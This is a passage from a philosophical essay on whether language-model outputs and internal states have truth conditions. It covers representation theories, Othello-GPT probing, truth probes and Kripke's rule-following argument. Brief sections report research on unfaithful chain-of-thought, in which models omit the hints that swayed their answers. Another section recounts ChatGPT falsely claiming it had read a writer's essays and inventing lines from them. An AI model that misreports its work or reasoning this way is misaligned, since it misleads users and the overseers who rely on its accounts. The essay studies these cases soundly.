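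Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, consider whether models are cultural technologies like photocopiers and printing presses. A photocopier has no intentions, but a photocopied page still means what the original meant. Models produce sentences nobody has written before, and Lederman and Mahowald argue that even these can inherit their meaning from human text. Even if nobody ever wrote "Peano taught in Bologna", its words and grammar come from people who used them meaningfully, and given what those words mean, the sentence is false.

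Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a copy keeps the original's meaning only if the copying process preserves it. They imagine a language, English*, whose speakers write the same strings as English speakers but mean very different things by them. A model trained on English* would plausibly end up with the same internal numbers and print the same outputs, so they conclude that models respond to statistical patterns and not to meaning. Even if they are right, the two models' outputs could still differ in meaning. In Hilary Putnam's thought experiment, people on another planet use "water" for a liquid that looks and behaves like ours but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, the two populations had the same beliefs about their liquids, but the word referred to different things. If the speakers' different histories can explain that difference, the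 models' different histories could also give their outputs different meanings.

New names are harder to explain with the photocopier comparison. When Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to rename a real historical figure and describe him, it described the life of "Marion Starlight", which closely matched Robespierre's. No human text had called him that, so the output had no earlier use of the name to copy. They suggest that such cases would be explained if the model had beliefs, desires and intentions.

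### Slips of the tongue

Stone and Stojnić argue that meaning doesn't depend on speakers' intentions, even when the speakers are human. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae might accidentally say, "Rats belong to the family Felidae." She has said something false and would lose the point in a trivia contest. In another example, a doctor wants his patient Mary to have her medicine at six o'clock. He looks at his watch, points at Mary's room and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But his watch has stopped, and Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. A nurse who gives Jane the medicine at the wrong time can fairly claim to have followed his instructions.

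Stone and Stojnić think the process that selects a word determines which word a speaker has produced. An idea activates several entries in the speaker's mental dictionary, and the most active one is selected, even if it is the wrong one. That entry belongs to a particular word because its history leads back to the coining of that word, and the conventions of the language give the word its meaning. They argue that a language model also selects items it has learned from text with the right history. A chess program's moves count as chess moves even though the program doesn't intend to follow the rules, and they think words work in a similar way. On this account, a model's output "Peano taught in Bologna" is false because the name it selected has a history that leads back to Peano and English conventions give the whole sentence its meaning.

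The account can also explain the example of the bat in the window. Sita's thought about an animal activated the word for the animal, so she produced that word, and what she said was false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye attribute this to her intention, but the selection process explains it equally well, so the example isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

Stone and Stojnić appeal to rules of discourse to explain what pronouns refer to. The linguist Andrew Kehler found that people reject the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." They hear it as a mistaken use of "her" for Reagan, and Stone and Stojnić say that people still hear it this way even when the speaker explains that she meant Thatcher. If speakers' intentions determined what pronouns refer to, the explanation should remove the problem.

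A defender of intentions can reply that the woman who said "rats" still intended to speak English and to make a claim. Her slip shows that a word can have its meaning without an intention to use that word, but not that a word can have meaning when its producer has no intentions at all. Stone and Stojnić's argument also requires that models select words in the relevant sense, which they admit is hard to establish by examining a network. The studies they cite for it date from 2019 and 2021 and examined BERT, an older model used mainly to analyse text rather than hold conversations. Their best evidence about chatbots is the coherence of the conversations, which a believer in ersatz meaning would explain differently.

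### Indifference and coherence

People sometimes confuse the claim that AI outputs are meaningless with the complaint that models don't care about truth. In 2024 Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT produces "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Even if they are right, whether a claim is true doesn't depend on whether its producer cares. A student bluffing through a history exam may name a city without caring whether it is the right one, but the examiner can still mark the answer right or wrong.

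The charge of indifference to truth conflicts with the view that outputs say nothing, because nobody can be indifferent to the truth of a claim unless there is a claim that could be true. Stone and Stojnić make a similar point about a conversation, published by the writer Amanda Guinzburg in 2025, in which she asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT replied that it was reading every word, though it had not retrieved the essays, and it attributed lines to her that she had never written. Calling this a hallucination implies that a better reply could have described her essays accurately.

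*Incentives or Ontology?* makes the other complaint, that language models produce coherence rather than truth. For example, "Peano taught in Bologna" fits smoothly into a text about an Italian mathematician but is false. But a coherent sentence can also be true. A library whose books were chosen by colour would be an unreliable place to look something up, but it would still contain many true sentences. Both complaints are reasons to check an output before relying on it, and checking makes sense only if the output can be true or false.

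### When a reader supplies the meaning

Suppose all the replies to Hattiangadi and Schoubye fail, and outputs have only derived content, which something has because people interpret it or intended it that way. A reader takes "Peano taught in Bologna" as ordinary English. This fixes C(o) as the set of situations in which Peano taught in Bologna, and the actual situation isn't one of them, whatever she goes on to think about the sentence. If she decided to use "Bologna" as her private name for another city, she would be assessing a different claim.

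English words mean what they do only because people use them in certain ways, just as Madrid is the capital of Spain only because people accept it as the capital. Grading an answer doesn't change how people use the words or which city they accept as the capital. An output with derived content can therefore be right or wrong regardless of how anyone grades it, provided that the reader settles its meaning first and doesn't adjust it to suit the verdict.

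Outputs that different people read differently are harder cases. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example "Malik is quite tall", where Malik is five years old and 130 centimetres tall. He is tall for his age and short for a human being. If a model printed this sentence with no context, one reader could judge it true and another false, and each would be right about the claim she had in mind. A judgement-independent verdict therefore applies to each reading of the sentence and not to the string itself. The user's question usually settles which reading applies. If she asked whether Malik was big for his age, the sentence can be read as saying that he is tall for a five-year-old. Where the question doesn't help, a grader should report which reading they assessed.

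If an output says only what its reader takes it to say, no reader can misread it. Someone who thought "Peano" was a brand of piano would understand a sentence containing the name as well as anyone else. We can count this as a mistake if history or public language fixes meaning, which is a good reason to prefer a view of that kind. But even if readers do fix what a sentence says, they can still be wrong about whether it is true.

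Derived content also needs somebody to supply it. People can easily do this for English sentences on a screen, but not yet for messages that two AI systems exchange in an undeciphered code, or for most of the internal states that lead a model to print "Bologna" instead of another city. If those messages and internal states have truth conditions, something other than a reader must provide them.

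## Does the standard depend on a theory of representation?

Just before a language model prints "Bologna", its network holds long lists of numbers that no reader has interpreted. If those numbers represent Peano as having taught in Bologna, they are incorrect whether or not anyone reads the output. But it isn't obvious that they represent anything. Philosophers have proposed conflicting theories of representation, which are accounts of what gives a state its content. These theories often imply the same verdict, so we can sometimes call an internal state correct or incorrect before philosophers agree on a theory.

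*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains why a theory is needed. It begins with a puzzle from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in which someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more symbols. A language model computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers, but the numbers come from text, so the model seems to have a version of the same problem, which the paper calls the vector grounding problem.

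Part of the confusion about the grounding problem comes from the word "grounding", which people use for connecting a word to other words, to a database, to the shared assumptions of a conversation, or to sights and movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the problem concerns only a fifth kind, referential grounding, which connects a representation to the thing it is about. Adding a camera doesn't automatically provide this. It would link the model's vector for "coconut" to a pattern of pixel values, but that pattern is another internal state, and we would still need to know what makes it about coconuts.

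### Lead or arsenic?

A simple device makes the theories easier to compare. Suppose a hand-held detector irradiates samples and has an internal state, R, that comes on when the detector picks up X-rays of a certain energy. Lead emits X-rays of that energy when irradiated, but arsenic emits X-rays of almost exactly the same energy. A technician points the detector at a sample that contains arsenic but no lead, and R comes on. R might be a false representation of lead or a true representation of something else.

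Fred Dretske's informational theory starts from the way smoke carries information about fire. Leaving aside some background conditions, his definition is:

**A state carries the information that p when the probability of p, given the state, is 1.**

Because arsenic sometimes turns R on, the probability of lead given R is below 1. R does carry the information that the sample contains lead or arsenic, but if nothing else ever turns R on, R can never be wrong. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the same problem for a frog. If flies usually cause a certain state in the frog's brain and bees occasionally do, a simple causal theory implies that the state means "fly or bee" and that the frog never makes a mistake. They hold that a genuine representation must be able to be wrong, since otherwise it is just an effect of whatever caused it.

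Dretske dealt with this by tying content to a learning period. If the factory calibrated the detector using only lead, then during calibration R carried the information that lead was present. R therefore represents lead from then on, and misrepresents the arsenic sample. The usual objection is that arsenic would also have turned R on in the factory if anyone had tried it, so even during calibration R was a sign of lead or arsenic.

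Jerry Fodor looked instead at which causes depend on which. Zebras cause people to think "zebra", and so do mules painted to look like zebras. But the mules have this effect only because zebras do, whereas zebras would still have it if no mule ever fooled anyone. Fodor concluded that the thought is about zebras and is an error when a mule causes it. His test is less helpful with the detector. Lead and arsenic both turn R on through the energy of their X-rays, and neither connection depends on the other, so there is no reason to treat arsenic as the mistaken cause.

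Functional (or teleosemantic) theories explain error more easily. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping it, and a heart that fails to pump still has that function. Ruth Millikan applied this idea to content, so that what a state represents depends on its function. Engineers kept the detector's design because R usually came on when lead was present. R therefore has the function of indicating lead, and it is false when it comes on for a sample that contains only arsenic.

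Functional theorists still disagree about details. Frogs snap at small dark things that fly past. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, follows Nicholas Shea, who holds that snapping survived in frogs because those things were usually flies or nutritious objects. On that view, a frog that snaps at a flying pellet is mistaken. Karen Neander thought the corresponding state in toads represents small, dark, moving objects. A flying pellet fits that description, so the toad's state is accurate even though the toad gets no food.

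Another approach, inferential role theory, explains a state's meaning by its effects. On this view, R means lead if it has the effects that a thought about lead would have, such as triggering a warning about a toxic metal and starting a calculation that uses the atomic weight of lead. When arsenic turns R on, the detector carries out steps that suit only lead, so R is false. The theory works well for a word like "and", whose role in reasoning determines when a sentence containing it is true. It is harder to see how a role could determine the truth conditions of "lead". Critics also object that if every connection contributes to meaning, changing one of a system's beliefs may change what all of them mean.

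Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a state means whatever the best overall interpretation of the system would assign to it. A good interpretation must make sense of what the system does as well as making it right. The detector prints "lead" and uses the atomic weight of lead, so it makes more sense as a lead detector that sometimes errs, even though it would always be right if its state meant "lead or arsenic". Correctness still doesn't depend on anyone's verdict, because the detector's whole pattern of behaviour determines which interpretation is best, and any actual interpreter can be wrong about that.

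| Theory | What R most plausibly represents | R when the sample contains only arsenic |
|---|---|---|
| Information, strict version | lead or arsenic | true |
| Information, fixed at calibration | lead | false |
| Fodor's dependence test | lead or arsenic | true |
| Function | lead | false |
| Inferential role | lead | false |
| Best interpretation | lead | false |

### Three rooms and six maps

Structural theories need an example with several states, because a single state has almost no structure. On these theories, a set of internal states represents a set of things by mirroring the relations among those things, as a map does. Williams describes the place cells in a rat's brain. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular place, and the cells for neighbouring places strongly excite one another. In several models of route planning, the rat uses these connections to find a short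 route to its goal before it moves.

Mirroring is not enough to fix content, as a small case shows. Suppose a cleaning robot has three internal states, a, b and c, each linked to the other two. It works in a flat where the kitchen, the hall and the study each open onto the other two. A good map pairs every state with a different room so that linked states go with adjacent rooms. There are three choices of room for a, then two for b, then one for c:

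**3 × 2 × 1 = 6 pairings**

All six pairings are equally good, because every state is linked to every other and every room adjoins every other. If the robot is in the kitchen while state a is on, the state is true on the two pairings that match a with the kitchen and false on the other four. The structure gives no reason to prefer any pairing, so it doesn't determine whether the state is true.

More structure rules out some pairings. If the kitchen and the study didn't adjoin, and a and c weren't linked, then b would have to stand for the hall, leaving two pairings. Adding an asymmetric relation, such as one room being larger than another, could reduce the two to one. But the flat upstairs may have the same plan, in which case the states would match it equally well. The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general worry in 1928, that if any relation can count, then any collection with enough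 members has some relation that matches the required pattern.

Most structural theorists therefore add that the system must use the match, and that its success must depend on how good the match is. In an example Williams borrows from Shea, slight differences in colour between neurons might happen to mirror something in the world, but they don't represent it because nothing in the brain responds to them. Even a structure that does affect behaviour could match the wrong thing. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might, by chance, mirror the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the asteroids have nothing to do with why the frog catches flies.

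With this addition, the robot's states can have definite contents and be wrong. Suppose state a is active in the kitchen, b in the hall and c in the study, and the robot uses the links between these states to plan a route to a charger in the study. It arrives reliably only because the states match the rooms in that order. If a builder then bricks up the door between the kitchen and the study, the link between a and c misrepresents the flat, and the robot drives into a wall. But the addition brings in causes and uses, so the structural theory is no longer really a rival to the causal and functional ones.

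### Identical networks on two planets

Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment suggests that the content of internal states may also depend on a system's surroundings. Twin Earth is a planet where the liquid called "water" is a different substance, XYZ. Suppose the two planets' libraries match letter for letter up to 1750, before anyone knew what either liquid was made of. Much later, engineers on each planet train a language model on their own copy of these matching texts. They use the same design and the same starting values, so the finished networks are identical. Each model enters the same internal state, W, just before it prints "There is water in the glass."

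Suppose both sentences are about the same glass, which is full of XYZ. On causal and functional theories, W is about H2O in the Earth model, because the writers of its library were in contact with H2O, and about XYZ in the twin model. So W is false in the Earth model and true in its twin. But a theory based only on structure or inference inside the network would have to assign both states the same content, perhaps that the glass contains a clear, drinkable liquid, which would make W true in both models.

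An engineer who compared every number in the two networks would find no difference. If causal or functional theories are right, examining a network's insides alone cannot reveal everything its states represent. The examiner also has to know which texts the network was trained on and what they were about.

### When the theories agree

The formula that o is correct exactly when w ∈ C(o) can be adapted to these disputes. Let o now be either an output or an internal state, and let C_T(o) be the set of situations in which o is true according to theory T. A second theory, U, supplies C_U(o). The actual situation, w, is the same for both. Then:

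1. If C_T(o) and C_U(o) are the same set, w belongs to one exactly when it belongs to the other.
2. So if two theories assign the same truth condition, they give the same verdict in every situation, however much they disagree about why o has that truth condition.
3. If the sets differ, the verdicts still agree unless w belongs to one set and not to the other.

R could mean "lead is present" or "lead or arsenic is present." On both interpretations, R is true if the sample contains lead and false if it contains neither element. They disagree only when the sample contains arsenic without lead. A technician who works where there is no arsenic can therefore grade every reading the detector gives without choosing a theory of representation.

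So the standard requires a state to have some content, but it doesn't require any one theory of how the state came to have it. The argument doesn't work against someone who denies that the state has any content, because then there is no set for w to belong to. The argument also matters less for English sentences on a screen, because anyone who accepts their ordinary meaning will use the same truth condition.

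When two theories disagree about what a state represents, one of them may be right. If so, the state has a definite truth condition, even if philosophers never discover what it is. If there is no fact about which theory is right, the state can be true on one theory and false on the other, and a grader has to say which she is using. Either way, her verdict doesn't make the state correct. She should choose the theory before she looks at the sample, as she would choose the reading of a sentence.

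### Lucie's credit score

The choice of theory can have practical consequences. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) describes an imaginary woman, Lucie, who applies for a mortgage. A neural network, SmartCredit, gives her a score of 550 on a scale from 1 to 1,000, and the bank turns her down. When she asks what the number means, the bank tells her that it represents how creditworthy she is, and she then asks what makes it mean that.

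The bank shows her the network, which has ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections. She points to a neuron whose output begins with 13,483 and asks what that number has to do with her. The bank replies that no single neuron's output means anything by itself. It also admits that the same network, trained on other data, could have estimated people's political affiliation or their favourite films, so the arithmetic alone does not make the output a credit score.

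The training does distinguish these possibilities. Programmers gave SmartCredit millions of old cases, each with a score from a human assessor, and the network adjusted its weights to bring its own scores closer to the assessors'. This suggests two candidates for what "550" represents:

- Lucie is a poor credit risk.
- A human assessor would have given Lucie 550.

If the assessors judged people like Lucie well, the claim about her and the claim about the assessors are either both true or both false. But if they distrusted people who, like Lucie, follow fans of French film, and Lucie would in fact repay in full, then "550" is false as a claim about her and true as a claim about the assessors.

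A functional theory can support either reading. Training rewarded closeness to the old scores, which favours the claim about assessors, but the bank presumably bought the system to avoid bad loans, which favours the claim about Lucie. An interpretationist would probably favour the claim about Lucie, because that is how the bank uses the number. Cappelen and Dever are externalists, who explain content by a system's history and surroundings. They argue that existing externalist theories need adapting because philosophers designed them around human beings. Lucie has grounds for complaint whichever reading is right, because either her score is false or the bank has treated an accurate prediction about assessors as a fact about her.

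### Text or world

A similar choice arises for language models, which learn to predict text. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, applies philosophers' theories of how maps and scientific models represent. An inaccurate map of Lisbon is still a map of Lisbon, which is a problem for theories that make similarity essential. Other theories let the user's intentions determine what a map represents. They imply that a tourist who navigates Brussels with a map of Lisbon turns it into a bad map of Brussels, when he is actually misusing a map of Lisbon. Ruyant prefers the view that norms of appropriate use determine what a model represents, which allows for both bad maps and misused ones.

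On this view, a language model represents a class of appropriate texts, which its makers define by selecting the training data and adjusting the model afterwards. When it continues "Venus is a" with "planet", the output stands for the English word, not a kind of astronomical object. Ruyant compares a conversation with a chatbot to fiction in which the user imagines how an exchange with a helpful assistant would go. A user who treats the replies as reports about the world is misusing the model, though she can adopt a reply and assert it herself.

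Ruyant gives three reasons for thinking that models don't represent the world directly. First, tokens are often fragments of words, as when a model splits "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired", and a fragment of a word doesn't stand for a fragment of a thing. Second, developers train the models on texts, not measurements. Third, the makers call them models of language. Ruyant admits that these reasons are debatable. One objection to the first is that the letters of "Paris" don't stand for districts of the city, but the word still names it. An objection to the second is that someone who has learned about Mars only from books can still have thoughts about Mars.

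If Ruyant is right, an internal state can be accurate while the sentence it produces is false. In Williams's example, Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but for a while few people hear about it. Most people go on writing "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", and so does a model that nobody has retrained. If the model's state represents "Warsaw" as the most likely next word, the state is accurate but the sentence is false. An inaccurate state can also produce a true sentence. Suppose a model is asked to continue a story, set before the move, about a boy who thinks Kraków is the capital. If the model makes him say "Warsaw", the sentence is true but a poor continuation.

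The verdicts on the model's internal state and on its output sentence don't conflict, because the state and the sentence have different contents. Someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right can ignore the state. An engineer who wants to repair a false answer has to consider it, because if the state is an accurate prediction about text, something else needs correcting.

The gap also depends on what counts as appropriate. Ruyant includes factual constraints among the norms that makers impose. If a text about Poland is appropriate only when it names the real capital, an internal state that represents "Warsaw" as appropriate after the capital has moved is inaccurate. In that case, representing appropriate text partly involves representing the world.

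Coelho Mollo and Millière base a more optimistic view on how models are trained. The first phase rewards the most likely next word, whether true or false, but the later phase, which uses human ratings, often rewards accuracy. They think this can give internal states the function of tracking the world, even in a model that has received only text. Williams agrees that the two phases set different standards of success.

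Lucie's case suggests an objection. Raters can reward a mistake they share, as with the misprinted laboratory report, so perhaps the states have the function of matching raters' beliefs rather than the facts. A functional theorist can answer that raters are often right because they have looked things up, so the facts help to explain which replies raters rewarded. This is plausible for capitals, which anyone can check, but much less plausible for questions on which raters could only guess.

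### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment on whether a model can represent something beyond its text-like training data used the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3". The training data didn't include the rules or a description of the board. The model, called Othello-GPT, still learned to predict mostly legal moves, and there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them all.

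To find out how, they trained probes. A probe is a small separate program that takes a network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing an input, and predicts something from them. These probes predicted whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank. They were wrong only 1.7% of the time, or about one square per board.

Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that this figure doesn't settle the matter, because the activations might contain only a record of the moves. A powerful enough probe could learn the rules of Othello during its own training and work out the board from that record, even if the model never did. The experimenters therefore altered the activations that the probe associated with a particular square, as if the disc on it had changed colour, and left the list of moves alone. The model's predictions shifted to moves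 that would be legal on the altered board, even for positions that no legal game could reach. So the model was using the information that the probe had found.

The experiment also gives a real example of the problem with the three rooms. Black can open an Othello game on C4, D3, E6 or F5, and these moves are rotations or reflections of one another. Someone who saw only the internal pattern, without the labels on the model's inputs and outputs, could match it to the board in at least four equally good ways. The labels remove the ambiguity because the input "F5" changes the pattern, and the pattern affects whether the model outputs "F5". As with the robot, the pattern's causes and uses determine what it represents.

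They don't settle whether Othello-GPT's states represent a board or a list of moves. In most games this makes no difference, because the list determines the position. But suppose two friends play on a wooden board, and one of them opens on F5 but writes down E6. Given her list, the model will represent a black disc on E6, which matches the position the list describes but not the wooden board. Since Othello-GPT learned only from lists, and no wooden board influenced its training, a functional theory favours the position the list describes.

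According to Millière and Buckner, later analysis suggests that Othello-GPT relies on many local and sometimes conflicting rules rather than one consistent procedure for keeping track of the board. Such rules can still produce states that carry information and guide moves, but it may be a mistake to interpret those states as a single, complete representation of the board.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models meet the main conditions of informational, causal, structural and functional theories of representation. They are more cautious about whether the models have minds, because beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for those inconclusive. But an internal state can be correct or incorrect even if the model has no beliefs, just as a map of Lisbon can be wrong.

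### Reading models in use

Othello is a small, closed domain, unlike the one chatbots deal with. Goldstein and Levinstein report two later studies, both from 2025, by Ameisen and colleagues and by Lindsey and colleagues, that traced how a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, turns inputs into outputs. The studies found that the model combines separately stored facts to answer a question. They also found that the same internal features became active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, and that separate parts of the network then put the output into a particular language. These features evidently don't just track one English word, but they might still track a pattern common to texts in all three languages, so the result narrows the textual reading without ruling it out.

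Other researchers have looked for a model's representation of truth itself. They collect statements they already know to be true or false, record the model's activations for each one, and train a probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe works on new statements, it might seem to show whether the model represents its own answers as true.

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested this by adding negation. According to Millière and Buckner, probes trained on a set of statements did worse than chance on their negations. Random guessing would get about half right, so a lower score suggests the probe has learned something that misleads it. If a probe ignores the word "not" and classifies 80 of 100 statements correctly, it will give their negations the same labels and get only 20 right, because negating a statement reverses its correct label. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest that such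 probes may pick up a feature that merely tends to accompany truth, such as being a simple positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

In other work, Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for treating an internal state as belief-like. It should be accurate, it should be logically consistent, the same method should decode it across different topics, and the model should use it to guide its outputs. A probe that fails on negations violates at least the second condition. Their criticism of the methods doesn't show that models lack a representation of truth that a better method could find.

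A newer method trains a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in English. Karvonen and colleagues (2026) call these systems activation oracles, and Goldstein and Levinstein report that the oracles have uncovered harmful tendencies that someone had introduced by further training. An oracle's answer can be plausible but false. If it reports that a state represents Bologna, the state may do something else, so a researcher still has to test whether changing the state changes what the examined model prints about Bologna.

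Changing a model's internal state can also help distinguish a misrepresentation from another kind of fault. Millière and Buckner describe a test using grammar. Suppose a model reads a sentence with a singular subject and wrongly predicts a plural verb. If a probe reads the internal state as "plural", and changing it to "singular" corrects the verb, there is good reason to think the state misrepresented the subject. If the probe reads the state as "singular" but the verb is still wrong, the fault probably lies elsewhere. The test assumes that the state has the function of representing grammatical number, so it applies a theory of representation and can't replace one.

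### Sydney or Canberra

Williams proposes an experiment that could decide between reading a state as about the world and reading it as about text. It needs cases in which the two come apart. The capital of Australia is Canberra, but "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney". Likewise, the capital of Nigeria is Abuja, but "Nigeria" probably occurs more often with "Lagos". The experiment would go as follows:

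1. Find a layer in which the arrangement of the vectors for countries and cities roughly matches both the real capitals and the patterns of words.
2. Adjust the arrangement to fit the real capitals more closely, and measure how the model's performance changes.
3. Starting again from the original, adjust the arrangement to fit the word patterns more closely, and measure again.
4. Compare the two changes.

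If the model performs better when its states fit the facts about capitals than when they fit word patterns, those states are about capitals. If the reverse is true, they are about words. The measure of performance has to suit the model's training. A model trained only to predict text succeeds by giving a high probability to the words people actually write, while success for a model adjusted to human preferences includes giving true answers. A text predictor might still represent the real capitals as a step towards predicting what various people would write about them.

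Merullo and colleagues found that some models answer questions about capitals by adding a particular vector partway through their processing. When they took the vector from the question about Poland and added it while the model was processing "China", the model tended towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. The experiment shows that the model uses a relation between vectors, but not whether the relation concerns cities or their names.

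Chen and colleagues (2023) trained probes to read latitude and longitude from the activations of two models, then pushed the activations towards or away from the correct location. Pushing them away made the models much worse at saying which country a city was in, and pushing them closer helped slightly. Williams points out that both models had learned only to predict text, but Chen and colleagues scored them on geography. Chen and colleagues also didn't try adjusting the activations to fit word patterns, so matching those patterns might have mattered more than matching the location.

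A clear result from Williams's experiment would favour some theories over others. Suppose the states matched the capitals and the word patterns equally well, but only the match with the capitals affected whether the model answered correctly. A purely informational or structural theory would give no reason to choose one content over the other. A theory that ties content to use would give a reason to choose the capitals, and that content would explain the model's successes and failures.

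The two networks on Earth and Twin Earth contain the same numbers and respond to every intervention in the same way, so no experiment on their behaviour could settle the dispute over them. Someone who thinks that W is false in one and true in the other has to argue from the networks' different histories.

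## What makes a chain of reasoning correct

Truth is a standard for single claims. A chain of reasoning also has steps, each leading from some claims to another, and a step isn't the kind of thing that can be true. Logicians call a step valid when it preserves truth, meaning that it can't lead from true premises to a false conclusion. If C(p) is the set of situations in which p is true, the definition is:

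**The step from p and q to r is valid exactly when every situation in both C(p) and C(q) is also in C(r).**

Suppose a chatbot reasons that lead turns the detector on and the detector is on, so the sample contains lead. The sample may well contain lead, but the step is invalid because arsenic also turns the detector on. If the sample contained arsenic and no lead, both premises would be true and the conclusion false.

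This definition is too generous for arithmetic. Suppose a user says that 16 of 64 test tubes contain lead and asks what fraction that is in its simplest form. A chatbot prints:

1. The fraction is 16/64.
2. The digit 6 appears on the top and the bottom, so it cancels, leaving 1/4.
3. So a quarter of the tubes contain lead.

The conclusion is true, since 4 × 16 = 64. Step 2 is absurd, but it is valid under the definition because 16/64 equals 1/4 in every possible situation. The step is wrong because it relies on a faulty rule. Cancelling any digit that appears on both top and bottom would also turn 12/24, which is a half, into 1/4. A step in arithmetic is valid when it follows a rule that never leads from true statements to a false one, whatever numbers we apply it to.

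### Answer, written steps and actual process

An evaluator who compares the last line with an answer key might write, "The model solved it correctly and its reasoning was sound." That sentence makes two claims, and most readers will hear a third:

- The answer is right. A quarter of the tubes do contain lead.
- The written steps are sound, which means that they are valid and start from true premises. Step 2 isn't valid.
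- The model reached its answer by those steps.

The evaluator has checked only the first claim. To check the second, she has to read the steps. The third is about what happened inside the model, which she can't establish by reading alone. She could test it by changing a step to see whether the answer changes, or by rewording the steps to see whether the answer stays the same. If she replaces step 2 with nonsense and the model still prints "a quarter", it probably didn't rely on step 2.

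Models of early 2025 often reached right answers through bad steps. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) gave 29 models olympiad-level maths problems about inequalities. They scored the final answers, then used other language models to check the working for flaws, such as deciding that an inequality always holds because it holds for a few chosen numbers. Even o1, a leading model at the time, gave a right answer with acceptable working less than 10% of the time. Requiring acceptable working as well as a right answer lowered one model's score by 65.5 percentage points. The judging models can make mistakes, so the exact figures are uncertain, but grading errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

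In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) studied the third claim by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint had evidently changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used no hints. They asked models whether one thing was larger than another, then reversed the question, and looked for pairs where a model tended to contradict itself by giving the same answer to both, with a plausible argument each time. They found this pattern in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length first. The lower figure suggests that Claude rarely contradicts itself in this way,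 but it doesn't show that the written steps produced the answers, because a model could answer consistently for reasons missing from its written reasoning.

A written argument can be valid even if the system reached its answer another way. A reader of a good proof learns why the theorem is true, however the proof was produced. The actual process matters more to people who want to predict what the system will do next, because a model that actually simplifies fractions by cancelling digits will soon get one wrong.

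### Plus and quus

The chatbot stated the rule behind step 2. More often a system prints only its results, and any finite set of results fits many rules. In a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, the philosopher Saul Kripke used this fact to question whether anybody follows one rule rather than another.

Imagine a woman who has never added numbers as large as 57. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives the definition of a rival to addition, which Kripke called quaddition, or "quus":

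**x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.**

Somebody asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that she has always used "+" to mean quus, so to go on as before she should answer 5. Her earlier answers don't refute him, because each was both the sum and the "quum". She might say that she learned a general instruction, such as "put two heaps together and count the result". But the sceptic can ask what she meant by "count", since she has only ever counted small heaps.

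The sceptic lets her cite any fact about her past behaviour or state of mind, and asks which one made it true that she meant plus. He isn't questioning her memory or her arithmetic. Kripke thought the suggestion that she meant something else was crazy, but he also thought that if it is false, some fact must make it false. The sceptic concludes that no such fact exists.

Kripke argued, in a long footnote and a 1984 lecture, that a machine cannot provide the missing fact, even though engineers can inspect its workings. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) reconstructs his argument with multiplication as the example. Real machines have limited storage, so none of them can give the product of every pair of numbers. An abstract program can, but a physical machine running it sometimes malfunctions and eventually breaks down.

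Let N be ten raised to a power larger than the number of particles in the visible universe. "Nultiplication" gives the product of two numbers when both are below N, and zero otherwise. No machine will ever receive an input on which nultiplication and multiplication differ, so the behaviour of a machine that multiplies fits both.

Whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on what it is supposed to do. This is Kripke's answer to the claim that a machine multiplies because it would give the product if nothing went wrong, and Burgess regards it as Kripke's most important point. Suppose a machine prints zero for some enormous pair of numbers. It has malfunctioned if it is supposed to be a multiplier, but worked perfectly if it is supposed to be a "nultiplier", which gives zero for that pair. The physics is the same either way. People usually settle the matter by asking what the designer intended,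 but they couldn't do that if the machine had fallen from the sky.

A trained network is less fully designed than a pocket calculator but more so than an object that fell from the sky. Its developers want it to give sums when users ask for them, but nobody wrote the procedure it uses to add. So we can learn what the network ought to print from its developers' intentions, but not how it arrives at what it does print.

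### Dispositions, functions and communities

According to the dispositional reply, somebody means addition by "+" if she is disposed to answer with the sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out three problems for it. First, most numbers are too long for anyone to take in before dying, so nobody is disposed to add them. Second, people are also disposed to make mistakes. If Smith always forgets to carry, he will say that 19 + 19 is 28, and on this account 28 is the right answer given what he means. Third, a rule determines what a person should say, which can't be read off from what she is disposed to say.

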